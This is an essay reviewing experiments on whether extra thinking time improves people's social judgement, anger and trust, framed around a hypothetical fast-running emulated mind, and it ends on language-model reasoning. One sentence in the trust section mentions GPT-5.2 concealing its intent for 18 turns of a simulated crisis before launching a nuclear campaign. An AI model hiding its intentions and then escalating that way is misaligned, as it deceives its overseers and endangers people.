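People of higher social class tend to do better on abstract problems, but Brienza and Grossmann (2017), in *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, found that they reasoned less wisely about conflicts with others. The researchers surveyed 2,145 people online and tested 299 more in a laboratory, using much the same standards of wise reasoning as Grossmann had used before. The difference remained when they took people's mental abilities into account. They attribute it to the way class shapes how people habitually approach others. They didn't measure quickness, but it is hard to see how these people's advantage on abstract problems helped them with quarrels.

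The same person can also reason well about one quarrel and badly about another. *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014) studied people's tendency to be wiser about other people's problems than about their own. The paradox is named after the biblical king, who gave famous judgements but managed his own life badly. Participants' age made no difference to this tendency. *Do bystanders always see more than the players?*, which combined six studies, found a small to moderate gap. It estimated that about 62% of people thinking about someone else's conflict would reason more wisely than the average person thinking about their own.

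As far as anyone knows, the people in those studies thought no faster about a stranger's quarrel than about their own. Their brains and education were the same in both cases, and only their stake in the outcome differed. If a friend told Ana about the dinner as though it had happened to another family, she might see at once that the brother was tired of looking after their father alone.

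## What people decide about others when they have less or more time to think

Psychologists can't change how fast someone's brain works, but they can change how long the person thinks before deciding. They randomly assign some people to answer by a deadline and others to wait before answering. The two groups should then be alike in temperament, intelligence and experience, unlike groups of naturally quick and naturally slow people.

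Making people wait before they answer is closer to what a fast mind could do with its extra time than giving them a deadline, which shows how they decide when hurried. Someone who has to wait ten seconds gets at least ten seconds to think, and an emulation running 100 times as fast as a person could do ten seconds' worth of thinking in a tenth of a second. If people treat each other better after a delay, a fast mind would probably treat others better too, provided it spent the extra time thinking about the decision.

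The match is imperfect because most of the delays last only seconds, whereas Ana at 100 times human speed gets more than three minutes in a single pause. A delay can also affect decisions in ways unrelated to thinking, such as by letting anger fade. But most of these experiments use strangers who have no quarrel and learn nothing new while they wait, so any difference should come mainly from the thinking.

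### Sharing money against the clock

Rand, Greene and Nowak asked in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012) whether people are selfish by instinct and generous only with effort, or the other way round. They ran ten studies with money games and found that people who decided faster gave more.

In one of these studies, groups of four students played a common-pool game, where giving helps the group but costs the giver. Some students had to decide within ten seconds, and the others had to wait at least ten seconds. Among those who kept to these limits, the hurried students gave 15 percentage points more of their money.

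Rand and colleagues attributed this to habit. Cooperating usually benefits people in daily life because they will meet the same people again, so they get used to doing it without thinking. Given time to think, they notice that nobody in an anonymous one-off game can reward or punish them, so they keep the money. On this account, someone who thought faster and used the extra time would be less generous to strangers.

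However, about half of the students in the hurried group missed the deadline, and the researchers left them out of the main comparison. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (*Registered Replication Report*, 2017) repeated the study with 3,596 people in 21 laboratories in 12 countries. The table shows how many percentage points more the hurried group gave.

| Who the researchers counted | Original study | Replication |
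|---|---|---|
| Only people who kept to the time limits | 15.3 | 10.4 |
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.4 |

With everyone included, the effect disappeared in the replication, and the 8.6 points in the original study could have been chance.

Excluding people who miss the deadline can make hurrying seem to change how much people give, even when it has no effect. Suppose that half of all players decide quickly and give 60% of their money, the other half decide slowly and give 40%, and the time limits don't change what anyone gives. In the hurried group, only the quick deciders answer in time. In the delayed group, everyone waits as told. If the researchers count everyone, both groups give 50% on average. If they drop the people who missed the deadline, the hurried group's average rises to 60%, while the delayed group's stays at 50%.

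This is a realistic worry because the 2012 studies found that people who decide quickly give more. In the replication, 66% of the hurried group missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of the delayed group answered too soon, so the exclusions removed far more people from the hurried group.

Rand (2017), in *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, replied that counting everyone could understate the effect of hurrying. If two-thirds of the hurried group didn't hurry, their answers would dilute any effect on the rest. The replication's margin of error allowed for an increase of as much as 1.86 points from hurrying. If that came only from the 34.1% who met the deadline, the effect on them could be as large as 1.86 / 0.341, or about 5.5 points. Rand also checked whether people who met the deadline differed in ways that might explain their generosity, such as how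 trusting they were or how well they understood the game. Adjusting for everything the laboratories had measured left the gap slightly larger, at 11.8 points, though they may not have measured the difference that mattered.

Rand also suggested that the countdown clock shown on the screen in the replication could have hidden a real effect in people who answered on time. Rand had proposed the clock, hoping it would help people do so, but those who saw it reach zero might have given less because they were annoyed or thought their choice no longer counted.

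This is unlikely. If hurrying raised giving by ten points among the third who met the deadline, but giving did not change overall, then missing the deadline must have lowered giving by about five points among the rest. Annoyance could do that, but it would be quite a coincidence if it almost exactly cancelled the increase from hurrying.

Even people who missed the deadline had usually hurried somewhat. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the hurried group took about 12 to 15 seconds on average, and the delayed group took 22 to 34. So the instructions roughly doubled the time people took, but hardly changed how much they gave. The experiment can't show how many of the delayed group spent the wait thinking about the decision rather than just waiting.

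### Results from many money games

Isler and colleagues avoided the problem of late answers by designing the experiment in *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) so that most people would meet the deadline, and they found more cooperation under time pressure. They described this as the first independent evidence of the effect. An earlier collection of 27 studies with time limits included 12 from groups unconnected with the original team, and none of those 12 had found that time pressure increased cooperation.

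That collection was part of *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, in which Rand combined 67 studies of 17,647 people. Besides setting deadlines, researchers had pushed people towards intuition by tiring them out first, giving them something to memorise while they decided, or telling them to trust their gut. Overall, Rand found that intuition increased cooperation by about six percentage points in games where keeping the money always paid best.

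*The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) updated this with 82 experiments and 29,315 people, including those who hadn't followed the instructions. The overall effect fell to 2.2 points, and it depended entirely on six experiments in which people were told to rely on emotion rather than reason. In those six, cooperation rose by about 15 points. Without them, the effect was one point, which could easily be chance. Among the experiments that used deadlines, it was 0.6 points.

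Kvarven and colleagues suspect that people told to follow their heart take this as a request to be nice. If so, the six experiments show that people will be generous when they believe someone wants them to be, which has nothing to do with how long they think. Even if the one-point effect is real, a single experiment would need about 50,000 people to have a good chance of detecting it.

A ten-second limit may also be too long to reveal people's first impulse. In most of these experiments, people could spend as long as they liked reading the rules and could decide before the clock started. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* put the rules and the decision on the same screen and made people answer extremely quickly. People then cooperated less, the opposite of the 2012 result, though some may not have had time to understand that cooperating would help the other player.

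Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, in *Altruism, fast and slow?* (2020), combined 60 experiments from 22 papers on giving money away with no prospect of getting anything back. They similarly found that pushing people towards intuition made no overall difference to how much they gave. They also ran a new experiment to test whether intuition made some people more generous and others less, so that the changes cancelled out, but found little sign of this.

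Capraro (2024), in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, combined experiments on cooperation, altruism, honesty, reciprocity and moral dilemmas. The results suggest that people protect themselves when they decide intuitively. They avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially when this might put themselves at risk), and dislike getting less than others. This fits Ana's first thought at the dinner table, that her brother still owed her money for the car. The results also suggest that a little more thought could matter more in a quarrel, where people feel under attack, than in a polite game with strangers.

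### First answers and second thoughts

To see whether people change their minds, researchers can ask the same person twice, because comparing two groups shows only whether the average changed. *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices* (Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys, 2021) reports seven studies that did this, using several money games.

In the first, 112 Hungarian students divided 100 points between themselves and a stranger, with each point worth about a cent. For example, they chose between keeping 61 points and keeping 51. To make the first answer as intuitive as possible, the researchers gave students four seconds to choose while remembering a pattern of crosses. Immediately afterwards, the students saw the same choice again, with nothing to remember and no time limit.

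| First answer | Final answer | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 42.8% |
| Fair | Fair | 39.6% |
| Fair | Selfish | 7.6% |
| Selfish | Fair | 8.8% |

About 82% of final answers were the same as the first. Only 15% of final selfish choices replaced a fair one, and only 18% of final fair choices replaced a selfish one. These results fit neither the idea that people are selfish by instinct and generous only after reflection, which predicts that most fair choices would first appear at the second attempt, nor the opposite idea, which predicts the same for selfish choices. The later studies had similar results overall.

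The few changes almost cancelled out, as only slightly more people became fair than became selfish. Large experiments that compare only averages would therefore show almost no effect, even though thinking changed some people's decisions.

People who have already given one answer might stick to it to seem consistent. To check this, Bago and colleagues gave the game to 82 other students who answered only once, with no time limit. These students made the selfish choice 43% of the time, compared with 50% for the main group's final answers. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

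The students who answered only once also took just 2.5 seconds on average, though they could have thought for an hour. The first answers given under a deadline took 2.0 seconds. A fast mind might also leave extra time unused. If a choice seems obvious to Ana after two seconds of her own time, she may see no reason to use the other 198 seconds of the pause.

The choice was also simple. Nobody had to work out what the stranger was feeling or what would happen next, so there was little left to discover by thinking longer. Ana has much more to consider when she chooses a reply, and might change her mind more often.

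### Choosing between one life and five

In sacrificial dilemmas, people decide whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save several. In a famous example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push someone off a footbridge into its path. Pushing is the "utilitarian" answer because it leads to fewer deaths, while refusing is the "deontological" answer because it follows a rule against killing.

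According to one influential theory, people first react emotionally against pushing, and need slow, effortful thought to overcome that reaction and count the lives. *Dual processes and moral conflict*, a 2017 paper by Białek and De Neys, describes some support for this. People who can hold more in mind at once tend to give more utilitarian answers. Limiting people's time, or giving them something else to think about, sometimes makes utilitarian answers less likely.

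In 2019 Bago and De Neys tested the theory by asking people twice, as in the money games, with about 100 people in each condition. Most of those who gave the utilitarian answer after reflecting had already given it the first time, when they were rushed. Other researchers have found that utilitarian answers don't take longer than deontological ones.

Asking people to explain their choices may affect them differently from just giving them more time. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral rules but no more sensitive to consequences. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the theory.

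Even a clear result here would not show that more thought improves moral judgement, because people disagree about the right answer. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, criticises the assumption that slow thinking is correct by definition. Someone who assumes this would be arguing in a circle if they decided that pushing is right because it takes longer to think of, and then counted every utilitarian answer as proof that slow thinking works.

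These dilemmas also differ from most moral problems between people because people are told exactly what will happen after each choice. Nobody has to judge whether the person on the bridge would consent or whether pushing them would stop the trolley. If Ana wonders whether to tell her father a painful truth, much of the difficulty is predicting how he will take it.

### Reading a stranger's feelings

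Judgements about feelings are easier to check than answers to moral dilemmas, because researchers can ask people what they felt. In *Trust Your Gut or Think Carefully?* (2016), Ma-Kellams and Lerner first surveyed 314 people to find out what the public expects. Some had to choose how to coach an employee to become better at working out what others feel. Of these, 74% would have told the employee to be intuitive and instinctive, and 26% to be analytical and systematic.

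The researchers then studied senior professionals on courses at Harvard. In one study, 72 of them paired up for three-minute mock job interviews. Afterwards, each person rated how strongly they had felt 20 emotions, such as pride and nervousness, and guessed their partner's ratings. They also answered three arithmetic trick questions. In one, they had to work out the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is ten cents, but the correct one is five.

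People who avoided these traps read their partners' feelings somewhat better, with a standardised link of .24. In a separate study of 449 professionals, those who avoided them also did better on the Eyes test, though the link was only .12. Those who got all three trick questions right scored 26.4 out of 36 on the Eyes test, compared with 24.9 for those who got none. The link remained after the researchers accounted for scores on part of an intelligence test. But the trick questions measure skill with numbers as well as carefulness, so the results don't show that careful thought caused the better scores.

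Ma-Kellams and Lerner tested that with another 74 professionals. Half spent three minutes writing about a time when trusting their intuition had turned out well, and the other half about a time when careful reasoning had. Everyone then did the mock interview. The average correlation between their guesses and their partners' own ratings was .76 in the careful group and .66 in the intuitive group. The difference is fairly large, about half a standard deviation, but it was only just statistically significant, so the true effect may be a good deal smaller.

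Both groups had the same three minutes with their partner, and the researchers didn't measure whether the careful group thought more during the interview. People in that group may have watched more closely or asked themselves better questions. The result is therefore evidence for thinking differently, and only indirectly for thinking longer.

Every participant was also judging a stranger's feelings. Ma-Kellams and Lerner point out that intuition may do better when people already know a lot about someone, as with friends. Ana has known her brother all her life, so she may be quite accurate when she instantly senses that he is upset, even if her immediate explanation for it is wrong.

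### When giving reasons does harm

Snap judgements of people can be accurate. Observers who watch a silent clip of a teacher for a few seconds can predict fairly well how the teacher's students will rate them. In 2010 the psychologist Nalini Ambady described experiments in which observers who had to think of reasons before giving their judgement made worse predictions than those who simply answered. Observers who had to do a distracting task at the same time did about as well as usual, so these judgements didn't seem to need much deliberate thought.

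This looks like the opposite of the interview result, but the tasks differ in several ways:

- The observers judged how good someone was at teaching in general, while the professionals judged what their partner had felt in the last three minutes.
- The clips were silent and very short, so the observers had little to reason about. The interviews gave people words, tone and expressions to combine.
- The standard for the clips was what students thought of the teacher. Students' opinions may rest partly on first impressions too, in which case an observer's first impression has a built-in advantage.
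- Ambady's observers had to find reasons for their judgement. The professionals were only in a careful frame of mind, and nobody asked them to justify anything.

The last difference may matter a great deal, because some of what makes a person seem warm or confident is hard to put into words. Someone who has to give reasons may rely on things that are easy to name, such as a smile or a neat shirt, and overlook the rest. Ma-Kellams and Lerner mention a similar finding, that people recognise faces less well after describing their details. Someone who thinks faster could avoid this by looking for longer without trying to explain their impression, though many people find it hard to think for long without using words.

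How clear the feelings are probably matters too. People can recognise a basic emotion in a photograph quickly, and Ma-Kellams and Lerner cite research in which thinking carefully usually didn't make them much more accurate. An article about the interview study in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggests that instinct may be enough when someone shows a feeling openly, but that it takes some work to tell whether a weak smile is an attempt at warmth or a sign of regret.

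### Haste and prejudice

In 2001, the psychologist Keith Payne published a well-known test of haste and prejudice. People briefly saw a Black or a white face, then a picture of a gun or a hand tool, and had to say which object it was. With no deadline, they made few mistakes but recognised guns faster after a Black face. When they had to answer within half a second, the bias showed up in their errors instead, and they mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face than after a white one.

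Payne used a simple model to separate bias from control. Let C be the chance that someone's answer is based on the object they saw. When it isn't, they guess, and A is the chance that they guess "gun". Then:

Chance of mistaking a tool for a gun = A × (1 − C)

Payne found that the deadline lowered C but left A unchanged, while the face affected only A. So haste made people rely more often on guesses that were already prejudiced, without increasing their prejudice.

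The numbers in this table are only illustrative. They assume that A is 0.6 after a Black face and 0.5 after a white one.

| Case | C | Errors after a Black face | Errors after a white face | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of time | 0.8 | 12% | 10% | 2 points |
| Short deadline | 0.4 | 36% | 30% | 6 points |

The bias is the same in both rows, but the deadline triples the harm it does.

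At 100 times human speed, a mind would have 50 seconds of thinking time in half a second, which is plenty to work out what a clear picture shows. C should then be high, and the bias would rarely decide the answer. But if the picture is too blurred to show whether the object is a gun, C stays low however long the mind thinks, and A still determines how it guesses.

Other people's motives are often unclear. If Ana believes that her brother is greedy and he makes a remark that could mean several things, she will tend to guess that he said it out of greed. Extra time will help her if she uses it to remember evidence against that guess, such as the boiler he paid for. If nothing she remembers settles the matter, she will fall back on her old opinion of him.

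### Too much thinking about one's own distress

Rumination is repetitive thinking about one's own distress that doesn't lead to a solution. In 1995 Sonja Lyubomirsky and Susan Nolen-Hoeksema tested how it affects people's judgement about others. They asked students, some of whom were in a low mood, to spend eight minutes thinking either about their feelings and the kind of person they were, or about things unconnected with themselves. In one experiment, the students then said how they would solve problems with other people.

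Students in a low mood who had thought about their feelings came up with less effective solutions. Those who had been distracted instead did about as well as students who weren't in a low mood. Thinking about themselves did little harm to students who had felt fine. In a related experiment, students in a low mood who had ruminated also interpreted imaginary situations more negatively.

Everyone spent the same eight minutes thinking, so the damage came from what they thought about while they felt low. A longer pause is risky for someone who will spend it dwelling on their own unhappiness. At 100 times human speed, eight minutes of rumination take less than five seconds of outside time. If Ana came to dinner already miserable, she could ruminate for most of those eight minutes while her brother passed the salt, and then answer him less well than if she had spoken at once.

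Distraction helped these students, although it gave them no new ideas about their problems. Someone who thinks fast could use it too. Ana could spend the first two minutes of a pause thinking about something else, then return to her brother's remark with more than a minute left. She would first have to notice her mood and want to change it.

### Which tasks gained from more thought

The results vary a lot by task, and the largest studies found the smallest effects.

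| Task | What more thinking did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common pool (Bouwmeester and colleagues) | No clear difference | 3,596 people gave 0.4 points more after a delay |
| Cooperation games without instructions to follow emotion (Kvarven and colleagues) | No clear difference | 76 experiments, with about 1 point less cooperation |
| Dividing points with a stranger (Bago and colleagues) | Changed few choices, in both directions | 112 people, with about 82% of answers unchanged |
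| Sacrificial dilemmas (Bago and De Neys) | Changed few final answers, with no agreed standard | About 100 people per condition |
| Reading a stranger's feelings in an interview (Ma-Kellams and Lerner) | Helped, though people thought more carefully rather than for longer | 74 people, with a gain of about half a standard deviation |
| Judging teachers from short clips (Ambady) | Harmed, when people had to find reasons | Less accurate predictions of students' ratings |
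| Telling tools from guns (Keith Payne) | Helped | Fewer errors linked to race than with a half-second deadline |
| Solving problems with others in a low mood (Lyubomirsky and Nolen-Hoeksema) | Harmed, when people dwelt on their feelings | Less effective solutions after eight minutes |

More time to think made little difference in the money games, perhaps because most people already knew whether they wanted to share. It helped people tell tools from guns because they had seen the answer and only needed a moment to use it. Judging from the money games, there is little reason to think that a longer pause at dinner will change Ana's mind if she wants to hurt her brother. But it could help her a good deal if she wants to be kind and only needs to put together what she already knows about him.

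The interview study comes closest to her situation, but it included only 74 people and didn't vary how long they could think. A better test would pause a conversation at random moments, for two seconds or for three minutes, and ask people each time what their partner was feeling.

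## Whether calming down and building trust can be sped up

Most people in the experiments on deadlines and delays had no reason to be angry. In a quarrel, a pause might help because anger fades with time, or because of what people think about while they wait. The difference matters because a fast mind can fit ten minutes of thought into a fraction of a second but can't make ten minutes pass sooner for anyone else.

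### Sleeping on an unfair offer

Researchers often study this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum such as 10 euros, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If they reject it, neither player gets anything, so rejecting a low offer means giving up money to punish the proposer. *The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining* (Fabiansson and Denson, 2012) cites earlier work in which players' anger predicted rejections better than how unfair they thought the offer was.

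In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) had 168 students in Maastricht play the game in pairs. Some of those who received an offer answered at once, while others saw the offer and then filled in a questionnaire for about ten minutes before answering.

*Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) tested a much longer delay with 1,250 people online. Players answered an offer immediately, then unexpectedly got a chance to change their answer 24 hours later. Some played for cash, and others for tickets in a lottery with six prizes of 500 euros.

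| Offer | Delay | Rejected at once | Rejected after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 euro out of 10 (Grimm and Mengel) | 10 minutes | 100% | 34% |
| 2 euros out of 10 (Grimm and Mengel) | 10 minutes | 84% | 25% |
| 2 euros out of 10, in cash (Oechssler and colleagues) | 24 hours | 43% | 39% |
| 2 lottery tickets out of 10 (Oechssler and colleagues) | 24 hours | 28% | 21% |

Waiting a day changed far fewer answers than waiting ten minutes, though a day is about 140 times as long. People who had already rejected an offer may have wanted to seem consistent, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. *Prosocial behavior and gender* (Espinosa and Kovářík, 2015) describes another version of the Maastricht experiment, in which students answered at once and could change their minds ten minutes later. They too rejected fewer offers the second time. The paper also reports that the ten-minute delay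 affected only men, though just 45 of the 216 students compared were women.

Much shorter delays can have the opposite effect. In *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate*, players had to wait between 1 and 15 seconds, and those who waited longer rejected more of the mildly unfair offers. Players rejected very unfair offers however long they waited.

Distraction may have helped the students more than the ten minutes did, because all three questionnaires gave them something to think about besides the offer. Some students answered questions about things like their favourite colour, some did puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, and some gave their opinions on social justice. The subject of the questionnaire made no difference, which is consistent with an effect of time alone but also with an effect of distraction.

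### What angry people do while they wait

Wang, Sivanathan and colleagues (2011), in *Retribution And Emotional Regulation*, tested this by controlling what people thought about. In one experiment, students received an unfair offer and then spent either 30 seconds or two and a half minutes writing about a trip to the grocery store, what they were feeling, or what they were thinking. After 30 seconds, the three groups punished equally. After two and a half minutes, those who wrote about their feelings punished more than the others. Both the length of the wait and what people thought about during it mattered, because a longer wait gave their thoughts more time to affect them.

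Distraction has a drawback when people have to deal with the same person again. Fabiansson and Denson had a supposed fellow student tell 87 people that their short speech was boring and a waste of time. For the next 20 minutes, some wrote about neutral subjects, such as the layout of their local supermarket. The others wrote about the speech task as a third person would see it and about what they had learned from it, which psychologists call reappraisal. The two groups were about equally angry while they wrote. But when they had to bargain with the person who had insulted them, the distracted group got angrier again, while the reappraisal group stayed calmer.

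The reappraisal group also made slightly more generous offers to everyone, averaging $3.90 out of $10 versus $3.41. But they rejected about as many offers as the other group, so being calmer didn't make them less willing to punish. They had a head start, because the researchers had told them beforehand that their partner seemed to be in a bad mood and not to take it personally.

A delay can also work by giving people time to think about consequences. In Osgood and Muraven's *Does counting to ten increase or decrease aggression*, 312 students read an insulting comment on an essay they had written. They then chose how long the supposed commenter would have to play a memory game with loud blasts of noise. Some first had to wait 30 seconds, which the researchers thought was too short for anger to fade but long enough to think.

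The wait cut the punishment by 2.7 minutes among students who had just done a task meant to tire their self-control and who knew that the other person could retaliate. It made no clear difference among the other students. When students had to remember seven digits during the wait, the benefit disappeared, which suggests it came from thinking. A fast mind could do the same thinking in milliseconds, but it would be thinking about its own safety and might be no kinder to someone who couldn't retaliate. The result is also less certain because a later replication in 23 laboratories found no sign that such tasks weaken self-control.

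All these people were dealing with strangers. In *Both partners' negative emotion drives aggression during couples' conflict*, McCurry, May and Donaldson (2024) had 52 couples race each other to press a button. The winner of each round chose how loud a blast of noise to play into their partner's headphones, on a scale from 1 to 8. When winners looked angry or disgusted as they chose, they picked an average of 5.6 if they could choose immediately and 3.7 if they had to wait first. Waits of 5, 10 and 15 seconds worked about equally well. The couples seemed to be enjoying themselves most of the time, so the results may not apply to serious fights.

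Waiting a few seconds before acting, even without much thought, may be enough to stop people from following a first impulse. But waiting doesn't always make people more merciful. VCU News' *Is revenge a dish best served cold* (2021) reports that most people prefer to retaliate at once, but those who dwell on past wrongs may prefer to wait for a bigger revenge. People who preferred delayed revenge were more willing to wait for it than for money.

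### Teaching people to look again

Outside the laboratory, people have to notice for themselves when they should wait. Becoming a Man (BAM), a programme for teenage boys in poor parts of Chicago, tries to teach this. In one of its first sessions, the boys split into pairs, and one boy in each pair gets 30 seconds to take a ball from the other. Almost all of them use force. The group leader then points out that nobody asked for the ball, and the boys who were holding it usually say they would have handed it over.

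*Thinking, Fast And Slow* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2017) reports two large trials that gave randomly chosen boys a place in the programme. Taking part reduced total arrests during the programme by 28–35% and arrests for violent crimes by 45–50%. A third trial, in a juvenile detention centre, tested a programme with some of the same elements and found that it reduced the number of boys who later returned to the centre by 21%.

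To test whether the programme made boys think for longer, Heller and colleagues had some of them play a game for money. Another player, secretly working for the researchers, treated them unfairly, and the boys could retaliate by taking money back. In a 2015 draft, the researchers report that boys from the programme thought 79% longer before acting than boys who hadn't been offered it. The difference shrank when the game prompted everyone to stop and reflect.

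But the boys from the programme took just as much money. This fits its aims, because the programme doesn't tell boys never to fight back. In some neighbourhoods, a boy who hands over his phone without a struggle may become a regular target. The same boy may react to a teacher who tells him to sit down as if his reputation were at stake, and the programme tries to help him notice the difference. If that is how it works, the extra thought prevents violence by correcting a few misreadings and leaves most decisions unchanged.

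The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. Surveys of the boys didn't show changes in self-control or emotional intelligence, or signs that having an adult mentor explained the results, but response rates were patchy.

Oeindrila Dube, Sandy Jo MacArthur and Anuj Shah tested a similar idea with 2,070 Chicago police officers. They randomly chose some for training in considering different explanations for what a person is doing. For example, a man who ignores an order to stop might be planning to run, or he might not have heard it. In the months after the training, these officers used force 23% less than the others. They also made fewer arrests when the decision was up to them, and were less likely to be injured, though they were just as active on patrol.

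Police officers can't always take more time, so the training probably helped partly by changing how they used the time they had. It may also have led them to slow down when they could, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

Grossmann and Kross came closer to changing only how people think. They had found that people reason more wisely about a friend's problems than about their own. In a further experiment, people imagined that their own partner had cheated on them. Some thought about it as an outsider would, asking why "he" or "she" felt that way instead of why "I" did. This group reasoned about as wisely as people who imagined a friend's partner cheating, without any cooling-off period. But the betrayal was only imagined, and it may be harder to think this way while furious.

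A fast mind could use this technique at any speed. Ana could ask herself, "Why is Ana so angry with her brother?" and have an answer before he finished his sentence. But like the boys in Chicago, she would first have to notice that her usual reaction might be wrong.

### When anger speeds up too, and when it doesn't

Anger involves the body as well as the brain. Hormones such as adrenaline raise the heart rate, and the body takes time to settle afterwards. An emulation of an angry person would therefore need some simulated body chemistry, and its designers would have to decide how fast that chemistry should run.

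Suppose Ana's anger would last 20 minutes at ordinary speed, whatever she thought about. The table shows how much reasoning she could do before it faded.

| How fast Ana runs | How long her anger lasts in outside time | Reasoning she does while angry |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at ordinary speed | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Everything 10,000 times faster | 0.12 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Reasoning 10,000 times faster, emotions 100 times faster | 12 seconds | 33 hours |
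| Reasoning 10,000 times faster, emotions at ordinary speed | 20 minutes | 139 days |

If everything speeds up together, Ana's anger feels the same to her as an ordinary person's, but for everyone else it is over almost immediately. In the two seconds before she has to answer her brother, she is angry for 0.12 seconds and then has what feels to her like more than five hours of calm, which puts her in a much better position than the original Ana. This is the strongest reason to think that a higher clock speed could improve how someone behaves in a quarrel, because she needs no new information or unusual self-control and only has to avoid speaking for the first 0.12 seconds.

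If only her reasoning speeds up, she has the same five hours to think but is angry the whole time. She might use the time to look for a kinder explanation, or to build a case against her brother so thorough that she still believes it after she calms down.

Angry thoughts can start the body's reaction again, so it is too simple to assume that Ana's anger lasts 20 minutes whatever she thinks about. She experiences those 20 minutes as 139 days, which gives her far more time for such thoughts than an ordinary person has. If she went over the insult once an hour of her own time, she would do so more than 3,300 times in those 20 minutes, and her body might not settle at all.

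On the other hand, fast reasoning could stop anger early. Fabiansson and Denson describe a theory that reappraisal works best before an emotion has fully developed. If Ana's anger took five seconds to build up, she would have almost 14 hours of her own time to reconsider the remark before the anger peaked. Someone good at reappraisal might rarely get very angry. The effect of the same design could therefore depend on temperament, making resentful people more resentful but calm people calmer.

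It isn't clear that anyone could run reasoning and emotion at different speeds in a mind built from a human brain, because brains don't have separate parts for the two. A designer could more easily leave the simulated hormones at ordinary speed, perhaps by mistake. Digital minds that aren't copied from humans may have nothing like adrenaline, though something else in them might keep a grievance going.

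None of these designs changes how long Ana's brother stays angry. If he needs 20 minutes, Ana lives through 139 days at full speed before he is ready to talk. Some evidence suggests that a long delay weakens people's reactions to how others treat them. In *Reciprocity under brief and long time delays*, participants acting as workers learned their wage, then chose how hard to work either within a few hours or several weeks later. The link between wages and effort was weaker after several weeks, apparently because of changes among the low-paid workers. After 139 days, Ana might care much less about the insult, but she might also find it hard to take her brother's still-fresh anger seriously.

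Ana could avoid this by calming down at full speed and then slowing to her brother's pace for the 20 minutes. This would also spare her months among people who seem almost frozen. Her calm might help him too. In the couples' game, when people could choose immediately, winners picked an average of 6.2 if both partners looked angry or disgusted and 5.1 if only the winner did, though the statistical evidence for this difference was weak. But if Ana looks calm a tenth of a second after a hurtful remark, her brother may conclude that she doesn't care what he thinks.

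### How long it takes to make a friend

Making up after a quarrel is easier for people who already trust each other, and trust usually takes much longer than 20 minutes to build. In a 2019 study, Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher at the University of Kansas, asked 355 adults who had recently moved about someone they had met since. He also followed 112 new students for nine weeks as they got to know people. He estimated that acquaintances need around 50 hours together to become casual friends, 90 hours to become friends, and more than 200 hours to become close friends.

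| Stage | Two humans, or a human and a fast mind | Two minds at 10,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Casual friends | 50 hours | 18 seconds |
| Friends | 90 hours | 32 seconds |
| Close friends | 200 hours | 72 seconds |

These hours don't necessarily cause friendship, because people who like each other choose to spend more time together. Hours at work or in class also counted for less than free time, and people grew closer when they joked, caught up on each other's lives and had serious conversations. A fast mind that chose its conversations well might therefore need fewer than 200 hours with a human.

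Two equally fast minds could compress all of the talking, joking, playing, quarrelling and making up, provided they had a simulated place to do it in, but not anything that depended on the outside world. If one of them had a human father in hospital for a month, the other would need the whole month to show that they would keep asking about him.

When a fast mind befriends a human, only the part the fast mind does alone can be sped up. Between meetings, Ana could review everything a new friend had told her, remember that his sister had an exam on Thursday and think of a better question to ask. During the meetings she would need to slow down. If she stayed at full speed, all 200 hours of them would last 228 years for her.

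Trust depends on what people do as well as on how long they have known each other. A simple calculation shows why thinking can't replace it. Suppose Ana meets someone who is equally likely to be reliable, in which case he keeps every promise, or unreliable, in which case he keeps nine out of ten. After he has kept n promises in a row, the chance that he is reliable is

1 / (1 + 0.9ⁿ)

That comes to 74% after 10 kept promises and 96% after 30. If he has one promise to keep each week, Ana needs 30 weeks to be 96% sure of him, however much she thinks about him in between. Two minds running at 10,000 times human speed could go through the same 30 promises in about half an hour, as long as the promises were about things in their own fast world.

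The calculation assumes that an unreliable person slips up at random. Someone waiting for a chance to betray Ana will keep all the small promises, much as GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns of a simulated crisis before launching a nuclear campaign. She would learn more from one occasion when keeping a promise required a big sacrifice from him, and such occasions may be years apart.

A pause doesn't seem to make people more worthy of trust either. *The effects of time delay in reciprocity games* (Neo, Yu and colleagues, 2013) compared the ultimatum game with a game in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. After a delay, people rejected fewer offers in the ultimatum game, but the delay made no difference to how much people returned in the other game.

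Time together may be valuable partly because people give up other things for it. When Ana's brother spends an evening with her, she knows he could have done something else. If Ana runs at full speed and works on other things between his sentences, the evening takes up very little of her attention, and he may be right to feel that it counts for less.

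## What happens when language models think longer about people

Researchers can show a language model the same quarrel a hundred times, letting it think at length in half of the attempts and making it answer at once in the rest. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same between attempts, so any consistent difference in its answers comes from the thinking. Nobody can run that experiment on a person, who would remember the earlier attempts, calm down during a long wait, or spend the wait thinking about something else.

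Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Researchers can switch this off in some models. They can also change the reasoning effort or stop the thinking after a set number of tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write).

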